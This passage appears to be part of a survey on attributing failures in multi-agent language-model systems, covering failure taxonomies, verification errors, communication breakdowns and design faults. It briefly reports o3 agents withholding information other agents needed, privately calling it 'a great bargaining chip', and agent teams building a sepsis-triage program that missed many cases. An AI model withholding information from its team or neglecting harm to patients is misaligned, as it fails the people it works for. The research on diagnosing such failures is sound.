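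The pattern can be very different in a system with two models. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) has a stronger model advise the one doing the task, and assigns each failed run one main failure mode. The most common modes are incorrect verification and ignored input, although ignored input is rare in MAST. Ignored input is especially prominent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, when the working model doesn't control when it receives advice. This makes sense, because unrequested advice gives the model more chances to ignore input. Ignored input is much less common on τ²-bench, which tests customer-service tasks.

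*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) sorts 1,196 failure episodes from public GitHub projects into 65 types. About 63 per cent of the episodes belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. The researchers also inspected 50 episodes individually and judged that 39 didn't fit MAST, though for 14 of the 50 this judgment differed from the one implied by the episode's type. The mismatch mostly reflects MAST's narrower scope. Many of the GitHub failures concern tools, outside services and infrastructure, and the collection includes single-agent systems, while MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination.

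More surprisingly, MAST also has no mode for a plain reasoning mistake. If the museum's analyst had multiplied 400,000 by 10 and got 40 million, MAST's modes would describe only the failure to catch the mistake. *MAADBench* (2026) adds a category for individual capability, which covers arithmetic and logical errors and agents that fall for misleading information. It also adds a category for error propagation, which covers actions that fail because of an earlier failure. This second category separates a mistake from its consequences, which MAST's original labels don't do.

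Some failure modes also depend on how the team shares information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies teams whose agents act for different people and keep private information. It finds no counterpart in these teams to MAST's conversation reset, loss of conversation history or step repetition, because it treats them as failures of a shared process. An agent in such a team can also fail one person by acting faithfully for another. MAST has no category for this because it assumes that the agents share a task.

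### Early stops, missing checks and wrong checks

The three verification modes can all end with a wrong answer reaching the user, but they call for different repairs.

Premature termination means that a run stops before the task is finished. Sebin and colleagues found in their traces that Kimi-K2 often quit just before solving the problem, and at other times looped indefinitely. They recommend using ordinary code with explicit conditions, instead of the model, to determine when a run stops. For a diagnosis agent, one condition might be that the alert has cleared.

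In failures of no or incomplete verification, the agents finish the task without checking the result well enough. ChatDev's chess program, for instance, passed review because the code compiled, although no agent had properly tested it against the rules of chess. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) distinguishes "it runs" from "it works as requested". Agents can also fail to check work passed on from earlier stages. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that worked in sequence on a forecast. The later agents committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

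Incorrect verification means that a check took place and gave the wrong result, as when the verifier in Wang and colleagues' traces accepted "simulated" distances. In practice, researchers apply the label more broadly. *Autonomous Repair*, for example, instructs its judge to mark incorrect verification whenever an agent gives an answer that no tool result supports, even if no agent tried to check it. The mode then includes guesses as well as bad checks, so its frequency can't be compared with MAST's.

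A check can also fail by rejecting good work. In a team of agents that searches for mathematical proofs, *Viva La Vida* (2026) traces verification failures to the rules around the verifier. Acceptance had to be unanimous, and the system treated an error in the checking process as a rejection, so one technical fault could block even a correct proof. A developer who saw only the label "incorrect verification" might try to improve the checking model's mathematics, which wouldn't fix the fault.

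Missing an error should not by itself make a final verifier responsible for a failure, because the verifier has, by definition, missed the error whenever its team submits a wrong answer. Blaming the verifier for every miss would make it responsible for all such failures, whatever the other agents did, and the developer would learn nothing about where the errors began.

Blaming the verifier would often be unfair. The museum trace could reasonably be labeled "incomplete verification" because nobody checked the year, but the verifier's instructions didn't include that check. Even with broader instructions, the verifier couldn't have noticed the wrong year if its input contained only "500,000 × €10". Before blaming a verifier, an investigator should find out whether the missed check was part of its job and whether it had the information to do it.

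Huang and colleagues followed 3,044 local errors and found that agents rarely repaired each other's mistakes. The agent that made the error corrected it or worked around it in about 35 per cent of cases. An orchestrator stepped in for 9.8 per cent, and another agent made the repair in only 1.4 per cent. Most of the rest were trivial or went unrepaired.

### The same errors in successful runs

Some of those 3,044 errors come from runs that succeeded. Huang and colleagues use the term "implicit failures" for local errors that did not individually decide the outcome. They found at least one in 75.2 per cent of failed runs and 54.3 per cent of successful runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the errors. In a human audit, both reviewers accepted 64 of the 73 errors they examined, and they also found 21 that the model had missed, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

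More than half of successful runs contained errors, so finding an error in a failed run is weak evidence that it caused the failure. Recovery only partly explains why runs with errors succeeded. Of the 225 errors in successful runs, 51 went unrepaired and entered later work without making the final answer wrong, perhaps because the wrong details did not matter to the question.

One way to find the more damaging modes is to compare how often they occur in failed and successful runs. Jha and colleagues did this for incorrect verification:

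| Model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

The gap is large for all three models. Step repetition, MAST's most common mode, is instead more frequent in Gemini-3-Flash's successful runs (71 per cent) than in its failed ones (59 per cent). Sebin and colleagues suggest that this model sometimes fails because it doesn't repeat steps enough. An engineer may need to query the same measurement several times to check whether a system has stabilised, and a judge given only the repeated query may label it a failure.

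Sebin and colleagues call failure modes "fatal" if they separate failed runs from successful ones. They name incorrect verification as the most prominent fatal mode but later list it among the recoverable ones. It is hard to classify because it appears in half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs.

The word "fatal" also overstates what the comparison can show. An agent may stop early because it has nothing left to try, so premature termination can be a result of a run that has already gone wrong. Part of the gap for incorrect verification may come from how judges apply the label. A judge who can tell that the answer is wrong is more likely to call the approval incorrect, while an equally careless check of a right answer may go unlabeled. The comparison is useful for choosing what to investigate first, but it can't establish that removing a failure mode would have made the run succeed.

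### What a label does not identify

Suppose someone applies MAST to the museum trace. Dropping the year at step 1 could count as disobeying the task specification or as withholding information. The analyst ignored the searcher's label at step 3, and the verification at step 4 was incomplete. The five-step trace therefore gets defensible labels from all three categories, but they don't show which error was decisive. MAST applies its labels to the whole trace, so they don't show which agents were involved either.

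Assigning one main failure mode to each run, as in *Ask Your Advisor*, makes the results easier to count, but the annotator has to decide which problem mattered most, and the taxonomy has no test for that. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) keeps several labels for each run because the causes can interact.

The same pattern in a trace can also have different causes. Li and colleagues compare two agents: one keeps retrying a failed tool call without using the error message, and the other sends a valid request to a service that has changed or gone offline. Both traces show failed calls, but in the first case the developer should improve the agent's recovery or limit its retries, while in the second the agent may have done nothing wrong. The developer needs the content of the request and the reply to tell the two cases apart.

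Failure labels may even change when the system attempts the same task again. Luan and colleagues ran a Magentic-One task, which involved finding a distance, several times. They found different types of failure across the runs, and in some runs they detected no symptom. A label from one run describes only that run, so a developer would need several runs to learn whether the system tends to fail in that way.

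## Did communication break down, or did one agent reason badly?

In the museum example, the analyst agent reported that 500,000 visitors at €10 each came to €5 million. It may not have received the year in the user's question. It may have had both the year and the searcher's "2024" label and ignored them, or it may have noticed the mismatch and wrongly decided that the latest figure was close enough. The message looks the same in all three cases, but the developer might have to fix each one differently, by changing what the orchestrator passes on, making the label harder to miss, or using a better model.

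An investigator who calls a failure a communication breakdown still has to decide which agent caused it. Either the sender withheld or distorted information, or the receiver ignored it.

### Four questions about each agent

An investigator can separate these explanations by asking, in this order:

1. What did the agent already know?
2. What did the other agents send it?
3. What did it pass on?
4. Would it have succeeded alone with complete information?

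A full trace usually answers everything except the last question, which needs an experiment.

The fault was in the orchestrator's request, which left out the year, and not in the searcher's reasoning. The searcher received only that request and its own instructions. It passed on the figure with its label, and would presumably have found the right one if it had received the user's question.

The analyst knew the ticket price and received the labelled figure. Whether it should have objected to the year depends on whether its input included the user's question. Either way, it passed on €5 million without the label, so anyone who read only its message couldn't tell which year the figure was for. The developer could test whether the analyst would have succeeded alone by giving it the question, the price and the figures for both years, and running it several times. If it nearly always answers €4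 million, it can do the task. If it often still picks 500,000, better messages won't help much.

It isn't always clear what an agent "knew", because it may have a long document open without having read the relevant fact. *TeamGym* (2026) measures this problem separately from poor communication by comparing three conditions. First, one agent gets all the facts that a problem needs. Then a team gets the same facts, split among its members. Finally, each member has to find its facts in source documents. The drop in success from the first condition to the second is the communication gap, and the further drop in the third is the retrieval gap. If the museum's 2023 figure had been on page 40 of a report that the searcher had open, the searcher might have missed it even after a clear request from the orchestrator.

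### What goes wrong in debates

In a debate, each agent first answers the same question alone, then reads the others' answers and revises its own, so it is fairly easy to see whether an error began with one agent or in the discussion. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* covers 7,300 runs on questions about medicine, finance, ethics, code and other subjects, mostly with teams of three to seven open-weight models. It sorts the 3,211 runs that ended with a wrong answer after more than one round into six categories, and a run can belong to several.

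| Category | Example | Share of failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | The group keeps a wrong reading of the question after a correction | 94.9% |
| Consensus | Agents agree before anyone checks the answer | 83.4% |
| Coordination | A moderator selects the wrong answer | 53.0% |
| Tools and evidence | An agent cites evidence that doesn't support its answer | 44.5% |
| Reasoning | An agent guesses or misreads the question | 43.3% |
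| Communication | Agents leave weak reasoning unchallenged | 14.2% |

Poor information sharing, one of the more specific labels under communication, appears in only 29 debates, less than 1 per cent. That rate is weak evidence about other kinds of team, because agents in a debate all get the same question and usually have little to withhold. Agents ignored information more often. They ignored a useful correction in 494 debates, and ignored or failed to share a tool result or other evidence in 300.

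Three annotators labelled 200 of the failed debates. Their Jaccard agreement (the number of labels annotators shared divided by the number any of them used) was 0.82 for the six categories and 0.73 for the finer labels. The automatic labels matched the annotators' settled labels well, with F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.84 (F1 combines the share of labels that are right with the share of true labels found).

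Reasoning errors appeared in 35 per cent of both failed and successful debates, while recovery failures appeared in 94 per cent of failed debates and only 37 per cent of successful ones. It is probably partly true that individual mistakes matter less than the group's failure to correct them, but this comparison makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The definition of a recovery failure includes not reaching the better-supported answer, so a debate that ends in a wrong answer is likely to meet it. The labelling prompts also differed. The prompt for failed debates presupposed a failure, while the one for successful debates hid the outcome and picked up more minor errors, so the equal rates of reasoning errors may hide a real difference.

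Comparing different set-ups on the same questions is more informative. On two collections of questions that require several facts, access to retrieved evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. Going from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Many of these teams apparently lacked facts that discussion could not supply.

The paper also tests whether a program can predict a failure one round before it starts. The program uses only changes in agents' answers and stated confidence, not their messages. For premature consensus, 60 per cent of its warnings were right and it caught 69 per cent of cases. For disagreements that the group failed to resolve, its predictions were right in 58 per cent of debates, while never giving a warning would have been right in 55 per cent. It did best at predicting when a group would fail to recover after an agent gave no answer, catching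 74 per cent of cases. A simple rule that warned whenever an agent gave no answer caught 92 per cent, but with more false alarms. The introduction's claim of "very high recall" overstates these results.

### Testing whether an agent tracks what others know

Some coordination failures happen because one agent misjudges what another knows or needs. *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) turns recorded failures of this kind into test questions. In one trace, a supervisor agent had account passwords, but the Spotify agent needed an access token. The tested model reads the trace up to the mistake and must work out what the Spotify agent needs and what the supervisor should do instead.

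Ishfaq and Melo started from traces with MAST's inter-agent misalignment label. They set aside 258 traces from a maths system in which the second agent only ran code and so had no beliefs to misjudge, then examined 242 others for conversion into questions. Only 39 of these showed an agent failing to take into account another agent's identifiable role, belief, intention or state of knowledge, and also met the other two requirements, which were to show what a better action would have been and to support a clear question and answer. The misalignment label is therefore weak evidence that an agent lost track of what another agent knew.

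Two annotators agreed on 17 of 18 traces (kappa 0.92), although eight of the 18 came from the maths system and were easy to rule out. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, passed 2 of 28 separate test questions, and passed the same two after training on the 39 items. The training changed the model so little that this result can't show whether the method works. The scoring is also crude. It counts words shared with a reference answer, so an answer can pass without identifying what the other agent knew.

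### Supplying the message or replacing the agent

A controlled test can separate these explanations better than reading the transcript can. If the same agent succeeds once the developer supplies the missing message, it could reason well enough. The developer can also give the original messages to a different model. If that model succeeds, the input was sufficient.

Both changes may work on the same run. Adding "2023" to the analyst's input would probably fix the museum run, but a more careful analyst that saw "2024" and asked which year the user wanted might also fix it. The test then shows two possible repairs but doesn't settle which agent was responsible.

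*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) supplies the missing messages in HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks based on a design from social psychology. Each agent gets shared facts, which favour a wrong answer, and facts that no other agent has. In one task, four agents choose between three destinations. One knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Only the two facts together rule out the bridge, and nobody tells the agents that their information differs. If both stay silent, correcting only one of them doesn't reveal the danger.

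Across 15 models, teams averaged 30.1 per cent accuracy, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7 per cent. On 18 of the tasks, Li, Naito and Shirado then forced every agent to disclose all its facts in the first round. Accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Since the models were the same, their reasoning must have been adequate for these tasks.

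A GPT-4.1 pipeline generated 57 of the 65 tasks and kept only those that agents with all the facts answered correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. That rule removes most tasks on which a team would fail through bad reasoning, so the results don't show that most failures in ordinary teams come from withheld facts.

A supplied message can also help an agent that already had the fact. In another condition, an extra agent summarised what the others had disclosed in each round. The summaries added no facts, yet Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy rose from 17.3 to 71.3 per cent. An investigator should check whether the agent overlooked a message before concluding that the message was missing.

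*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tests reasoning without communication by giving one agent both of the partial views that a pair would hold and having it combine them. Across eleven models, the single agent kept 93 to 99 per cent of its full-information score. Splitting the views between two agents caused a loss three to ten times as large, and this coordination loss made up 80 to 86 per cent of the total gap.

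#### Distorted messages

Agents can share a fact and still misunderstand each other. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of agents the same maze with different cells hidden, so they had to combine their maps. In one run, a Grok-3 agent gave positions as row and then column, and its partner, another copy of Grok-3, read them as column and then row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) read the same in either order, so neither exposed the mix-up. The first agent had also described a cell it couldn't see as a path, so the run contained an individual error as well as a communication failure.

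Davidson and colleagues also kept the first few messages of a conversation and let a different model take over from one of the agents. A single opening message from the stronger model o3 substantially improved the results of weaker models, because it set out a coordinate system for them to follow. When o3 replaced one of two weak models, it helped less the longer the two had already talked. A stronger replacement can therefore fail because of earlier messages, even if the agent it replaced was also reasoning badly.

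#### Withheld messages

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests whether agents share information when they lose nothing by sharing. Ten copies of a model hold different pieces of information and need four pieces to complete each task. The researchers instructed them to maximise the group's revenue. In the first test, the researchers automated all requests, so agents only had to decide whether to answer. In the second, they automated all answers, so agents only had to make requests and submit finished tasks. The table gives the tasks completed as a share of what a perfect team would complete.

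| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |

The o3 agents could do the tasks but didn't reliably send what others needed. One of them, in its private reasoning, called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no bargaining. A small bonus for sharing nearly tripled their output. By contrast, Gemini-2.5-Flash answered requests but was bad at making them or submitting tasks.

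However, automating requests can itself change how agents behave. In ordinary runs, teams of o3-mini answered 94.6 per cent of requests and completed 50.4 per cent of the possible tasks. They completed only 17.2 per cent when requests were automated. Yadav and colleagues count this as withholding, but it is hard to see how withholding explains the ordinary runs.

#### Enough information, wrong answer

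Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Silo-Bench* that agents communicate actively but fail to combine what they receive, a very different diagnosis from that of HiddenBench. They split data among 2 to 100 agents, which must all compute the same answer, such as the largest number or a sorted list. The best of three models succeeded 36.9 per cent of the time.

Their logs support this only in part. They classified about 300 runs, half of them successful. In 28.6 per cent, agents had received all the data and still computed a wrong answer, such as 619 instead of 620. But in 37.2 per cent, an agent submitted its answer before hearing from enough of the others. The researchers also treat partly correct answers as a sign that agents held nearly all the data, but an agent can get close to the right answer with incomplete data.

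Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. HiddenBench's facts are easy to combine once an agent mentions them. Silo-Bench's hardest tasks are usually too difficult even for a single agent with all the information. A GPT-OSS-120B agent given a 50-agent team's data succeeded only 26.7 per cent of the time. The team never succeeded, so coordination made a hard problem worse.

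### Will better models remove these failures?

In the maze experiments, larger models and those that reason at length before answering tended to collaborate better, with exceptions. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) simulated teams defending a perimeter. Randomly losing messages changed the share of breaches by at most 2 percentage points, while giving a cheap model more authority to decide raised it by 38 points. A near-frontier model with the same added authority did as well as the cheap model with little authority. The choice of model clearly mattered more than message loss in that simulation, but the task was not a demanding test of communication, since losing messages made so little difference.

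Current models could still improve a lot. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested 19 models in 25,960 runs. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, with 76.6, or 82.2 at high reasoning effort. Sharing was the second-hardest of the six skills, after initiative.

General capability is also a poor guide to how a particular model will behave. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tests whether agents use a shared store to coordinate. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 50 runs and the much smaller GPT-5-nano in 45 of 49, but Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only 2 of 50. The models differed mainly in whether they wrote to the store, not in whether they read it. Nobody had prompted the agents to coordinate, so an explicit instruction might remove much of this difference. Yadav and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation between capability and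 group performance (r = 0.16), but with only eight models they could easily have missed a fairly strong one.

The same models do much better under a different protocol, which is the best evidence against simply waiting for better models. Li, Naito and Shirado had each agent spend two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong, before a final vote. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 80.0 per cent, although no one told the agents that their information differed. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) uses a controller that chooses which agent speaks next and what to ask it for, such as a new fact from the agent that has spoken least. The controller raised accuracy on similar tasks across 12 models, and teams using it sometimes beat teams in which every agent had all the facts from the start.

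These gains also suggest that such failures are not an inevitable result of coordination. The failures depend on both how the model tends to behave and the rules of the conversation, and for now developers can change the rules more easily.

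## When is the system's design at fault and not the blamed agent?

### Can the design be blamed for anything?

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewed 164 scholarly works along with practitioners' records and concluded that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system. A sceptic could reply that this is bound to be true if "elsewhere" is broad enough, because for almost any mistake, somebody could have added another check, written a clearer prompt or chosen a better model. If the museum's analyst had multiplied 400,000 by 10 and got 40 million, one could still blame the developer for not giving it a calculator. Blaming the system this broadly would fit every failure, so it wouldn't help anyone decide what to fix.

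I think the objection works against vague claims about "the design", but a specific one can fail a test.

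## When is the system's design at fault and not the blamed agent?

The verifier in the museum trace approved €5 million when the right answer was €4 million, but it followed its instructions exactly. Its system prompt told it to check only arithmetic, and 500,000 times 10 is 5 million. A judge could easily name it as the responsible agent, since its job was to catch errors. However, a stronger model with the same prompt might well approve the figure too. Adding one sentence to the prompt and giving the verifier access to the user's question would probably have prevented the approval.

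The standard definition of failure attribution doesn't allow a method to blame the system's design. Zhang and colleagues ask for an agent and a step, so a method has to name an agent even when every agent did as instructed. It can't name the person who wrote the verifier's prompt, because that person doesn't appear in the trace.

### Design choices that shift the blame

Several design faults could produce the museum failure. The first and last faults in this table are in the example as described, and the others are variations that would leave nearly the same messages in the trace.

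| Design choice | Possible fault | Agent likely to get the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Role descriptions | The verifier's prompt covers only arithmetic | Verifier |
| Who may message whom | The analyst can't ask the searcher for another year | Analyst |
| What context each agent receives | The analyst gets the figure and the price, but not the user's question | Analyst |
| Who may stop the run | The verifier's approval ends the run automatically | Verifier |
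| Who owns the final check | Nobody has to compare the answer with the question | Orchestrator |

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* also lists whether agents act in turn or all at once, how the system combines their answers, and what it does when an agent times out or returns something unusable. Developers often leave the handling of timeouts and unusable output to whatever the code happens to do.

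### Changing the design and keeping the model

Cemri and colleagues, who built the MAST taxonomy of failure modes, tried two repairs on ChatDev, the simulated software company, without changing the model. The system's agents had to write 32 small programs, and the original system succeeded on 25.0 per cent of them.

The first repair to ChatDev rewrote the role prompts so that only the senior agent in a conversation could end it. This raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points, to 34.4 per cent. The second changed the workflow so that code went back through review until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the problems were solved, or until the system reached a maximum number of rounds. This raised the success rate by 15.6 points over the original, to 40.6 per cent. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems where ChatDev already scored 89.6 per cent,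 the repairs added only 0.7 and 1.9 points.

In AG2, a team of agents that solves maths problems, a better-organised prompt with a section on verification raised accuracy by about 5 points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Splitting the work among a problem solver, a coder and a verifier raised it almost as much with GPT-4o, but by less than 1 point with GPT-4.

These results suggest that design matters, but the largest gain is uncertain. On 32 tasks, 15.6 points is five more working programs, and a rough calculation that treats the two sets of runs as independent gives a standard error of nearly 12 points. ChatDev still failed on 19 of the 32 tasks after the better repair. Cemri and colleagues conclude that teams like this need more fundamental design changes. That may be right, but the remaining failures don't establish it, because the model might have been too weak for those programs. Running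 the repaired design with a stronger model would help show whether the model or the design was at fault.

### Different arrangements, different failures

A design can also change how a team fails without clearly changing how often. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* compares five arrangements of the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, with the same tools and prompt template. Each team forecast the outcomes of 100 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without web search. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. Always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25.

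| Arrangement | How it works | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | One agent researches, the next analyses, the last forecasts | 0.153 |
| Independent ensemble | Three agents forecast separately, and a program combines the results | 0.159 |
| Orchestrator and specialists | One agent divides the question and combines the answers | 0.162 |
| Debate | Three agents read each other's forecasts and revise their own | 0.170 |
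| Consensus | Agents revise until they nearly agree or run out of rounds | 0.181 |

The ranking is weak evidence because none of the ten pairwise differences is statistically significant at the usual threshold, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. No team beat the market price, which scored 0.152.

The teams' forecasts differed widely on some individual questions. When the question was whether oil would reach a certain price, which it did, the pipeline gave a probability of 85 per cent and the independent ensemble 58, but the debate ended at 12 and the consensus team at 15. On whether an actress would receive an award nomination, which she did, four teams gave between 83 and 87 per cent, while the consensus team's agents started from different forecasts and settled on 35. The pipeline typically failed through the unsupported confidence described earlier, with later agents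 building on research that had found almost nothing.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that debaters would abandon correct minority views and that forced agreement would erase useful differences. They also predicted, wrongly, that the orchestrator would produce well-calibrated forecasts. The examples are the questions on which the teams disagreed most, and each forecast came from a single run, so some of the disagreement is probably due to chance.

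Still, they show how an attribution could blame an agent for a fault in the system's design. The system required the consensus team's agents to keep revising until they agreed. Someone reading the team's log on the actress would presumably find an agent that gave up a better forecast, and could reasonably label that step the decisive error. But a developer who replaced only that agent would leave its successor under the same pressure to agree.

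### When nobody owns the whole result

No agent on the museum team was responsible for whether the final answer fitted the question. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied a more serious version of this gap. They had Claude models build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

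No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating even 27 patients at $4,000 each while discharging the rest at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The experiment measures which goal the agents gave up. A single agent did all the work in one condition, while in the other a project manager split it into eight modules for eight coders, one module each. The manager and coders all ran on the same model.

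The teams generally caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agents did. The share caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points lower with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 points lower with Opus 4.1 and 1 point lower with Sonnet 4.6. A model that caught sepsis cases when working alone could fail to catch many of them as part of a team, so the model's values or ability can't by themselves explain the team's result.

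Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the psychological term for bystanders each leaving an emergency to someone else. The coders in the teams stuck to their modules. Teams ran the complete program on real data less often than single agents did, so they less often noticed that it would harm patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix it.

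Averaged over the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the cases. When the analysis controlled for whether any agent had tested the whole program, found harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to 4 points, so these three behaviours account for 84 per cent of it. This is only a correlation, and the labels for the behaviours may be biased because Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned them knowing how each run had turned out. It had to support each label with a quotation, which should limit the bias but may not remove it.

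Changing the team gives stronger evidence. In one version, the manager named a coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to edit any file. Across the models, this raised the share of cases that teams caught by about 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. A written safety specification alone raised it by 15 points, and the two changes together raised it by 32, enough to bring teams reliably back to the level of single agents.

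Several more obvious repairs didn't work reliably. Having agents review each other's code didn't close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety and should fix any problem it saw didn't close it either. Those coders had much the same duty as the safety lead, but apparently giving it to all of them was not enough. A developer who blames the coders for ignoring a safety problem and rewrites their prompts could easily end up with this version.

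The results were less consistent on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance limiting misinformation against page views. Mythos Preview had a gap of only 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Combining the safety lead and the specification was again the most reliable fix, but the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All the models were Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently in teams.

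### Tracing failures to documents and tools

These experiments test a suspected fault, but a developer first needs to know which part of the design to suspect. Two systems try to find that part automatically, although both diagnose single agents rather than teams.

*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) looks for faults in the material an assistant works from: its system prompt, tool descriptions, reference documents and written procedures. For example, an assistant might apply a $50,000 approval limit because its procedure file is out of date and the limit is now $25,000. The assistant's reasoning is fine, and a better model would probably make the same mistake.

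Starting from the user's correction, a language model compares what the user expected with what the assistant gave, then works backwards through the trace to the earliest step that could have introduced the difference. A second stage opens and checks the suspected files, because a missing document and an outdated one can look the same in a conversation. For faults in reference documents, opening the files raised the share of correct decisions about whether to create or update a document from 33 to 83 per cent.

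Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 60 synthetic failures. It found the right step in 72.7 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 59 to 85) and recommended the right kind of change to the right file in 82 per cent (69 to 92). It identified faulty procedures and system prompts every time, but faulty tool descriptions only two thirds of the time. A wrong database query, for instance, can come from the tool's description or from the procedure that told the assistant how to use it. (72.7 per cent of 60 isn't a whole number, so the figure may average several runs or leave some failures out.)

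The method found the right repair more often than the right step, which is encouraging because a developer mostly needs to know which file to change. But all 60 failures had a fault planted in the assistant's material or in how it retrieved that material, and none came from bad reasoning by the model. The test therefore measures how well the method chooses between parts of the design, but not how well it tells a design fault from an agent's own mistake, as the museum's developer needs it to do.

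*VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) goes further by testing the suspected repair. A language model reads a coding agent's failed runs and edits the agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and workflow around its model. Before submitting an edit, the editing model can try the new harness on a failed task, replay a recorded failure, or remove a single step to see whether the failure still occurs.

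Reading alone was not very reliable. When they put a known fault into a run and asked a language model to find it in the trace, the model named the faulty step or one next to it only 57.3 per cent of the time. They also prove that there is a limit to what reading can achieve. Suppose a failure has one of two causes, with probabilities $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, and let $\beta_0$ measure how similar the available evidence would look under each. It is 1 if the evidence is equally likely under both and 0 if it reveals the cause. However carefully somebody rereads that evidence, the chance of choosing the wrong repair is at least

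$$\lambda(1-\lambda)\beta_0^2.$$

If the $j$-th new test has an overlap of at most $\rho_j$, then after $n$ tests the best possible rule is wrong with probability at most

$$\tfrac12\,\beta_0\,\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_n.$$

In the museum case, the analyst might never have received the question, or it might have received the question and ignored the year. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both causes are equally likely and a trace of outputs gives an overlap of 0.8. Someone reading only that trace would have at least a 16 per cent chance of choosing the wrong repair. Two tests with overlaps of 0.5 each would lower the best achievable error to 10 per cent or less. A trace that included the analyst's inputs would show immediately whether it had received the question.

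The coding experiments also give direct evidence that design matters. Using the same model, the agent solved 42.3 per cent of 108 unseen Python tasks with the best harness and 34.0 per cent with the original. That harness came from a single run of the editing process, but the full version of VERSE also improved all four existing editing methods that the researchers added it to.

### Does blaming the design explain too much?

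*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviews 164 scholarly works along with practitioners' records and concludes that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system. A sceptic could reply that this is bound to be true if "elsewhere" is broad enough, and that an explanation that fits every failure doesn't help anyone choose a repair. For almost any mistake, somebody could have added another check, written a clearer prompt or chosen a better model. If the museum's analyst had multiplied 400,000 by 10 and got 40 million, someone could still blame the developer for not giving it a calculator.

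The objection applies to vague claims about "the design", but a test can show that a specific claim is false. If the museum's developer suspects the verifier's instructions, the developer can give the verifier the user's question, tell it to check the answer against that question, keep every model the same, and run the old and new versions on a few hundred tasks. If the new version does no better, the diagnosis, or at least the repair, was wrong.

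Specific claims often fail. In the logs that Wang, Ge and colleagues analysed, a draft edit fixed a failed task that it targeted in only 17 of 170 trials. The test also needs many tasks, because a repair for one task can break others. The edits the system submitted fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134, counting only changes that held up on a second run. Half of all changes in outcome did not hold up. A developer who re-ran only the museum question could easily accept a new verifier that rejects good answers to other questions.

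A fair comparison between a team and a single agent must also account for differences in their prompts. Srinivasan and colleagues' safety lead might have helped only because the prompts mentioned safety more often, so they also ran a single agent with an added safety reminder. They then judged the teams against the range between the single-agent results with and without the reminder.

A successful test shows that the new design prevents more failures over many tasks, but not that the old design caused a particular failure. In the museum trace, the decisive error under the earliest-correction rule is still the orchestrator's omission of the year, even if the developer's best fix is to change the verifier's prompt.

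The result may also hold only for the model tested. Wang, Ge and colleagues moved ten harnesses, tuned for one model, to two others and found almost no benefit on average. One harness was an exception because it helped Qwen3-Coder-480B. With the original harness, Qwen wrote every code change inside a shell command, where a misplaced quotation mark could ruin the change. The new harness supplied a separate editing tool, reminders and fixes for common errors, and raised Qwen's success rate from 13.9 to 21.0 per cent. The same harness raised DeepSeek V3.2's rate only from 28.1 to 29.0 per cent, so the missing tool was a serious design fault for Qwen but apparently hardly one for DeepSeek. An annotator reading Qwen's original logs would see the agent mangling its own commands and would probably blame the agent.

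## Do human experts agree on who was responsible?

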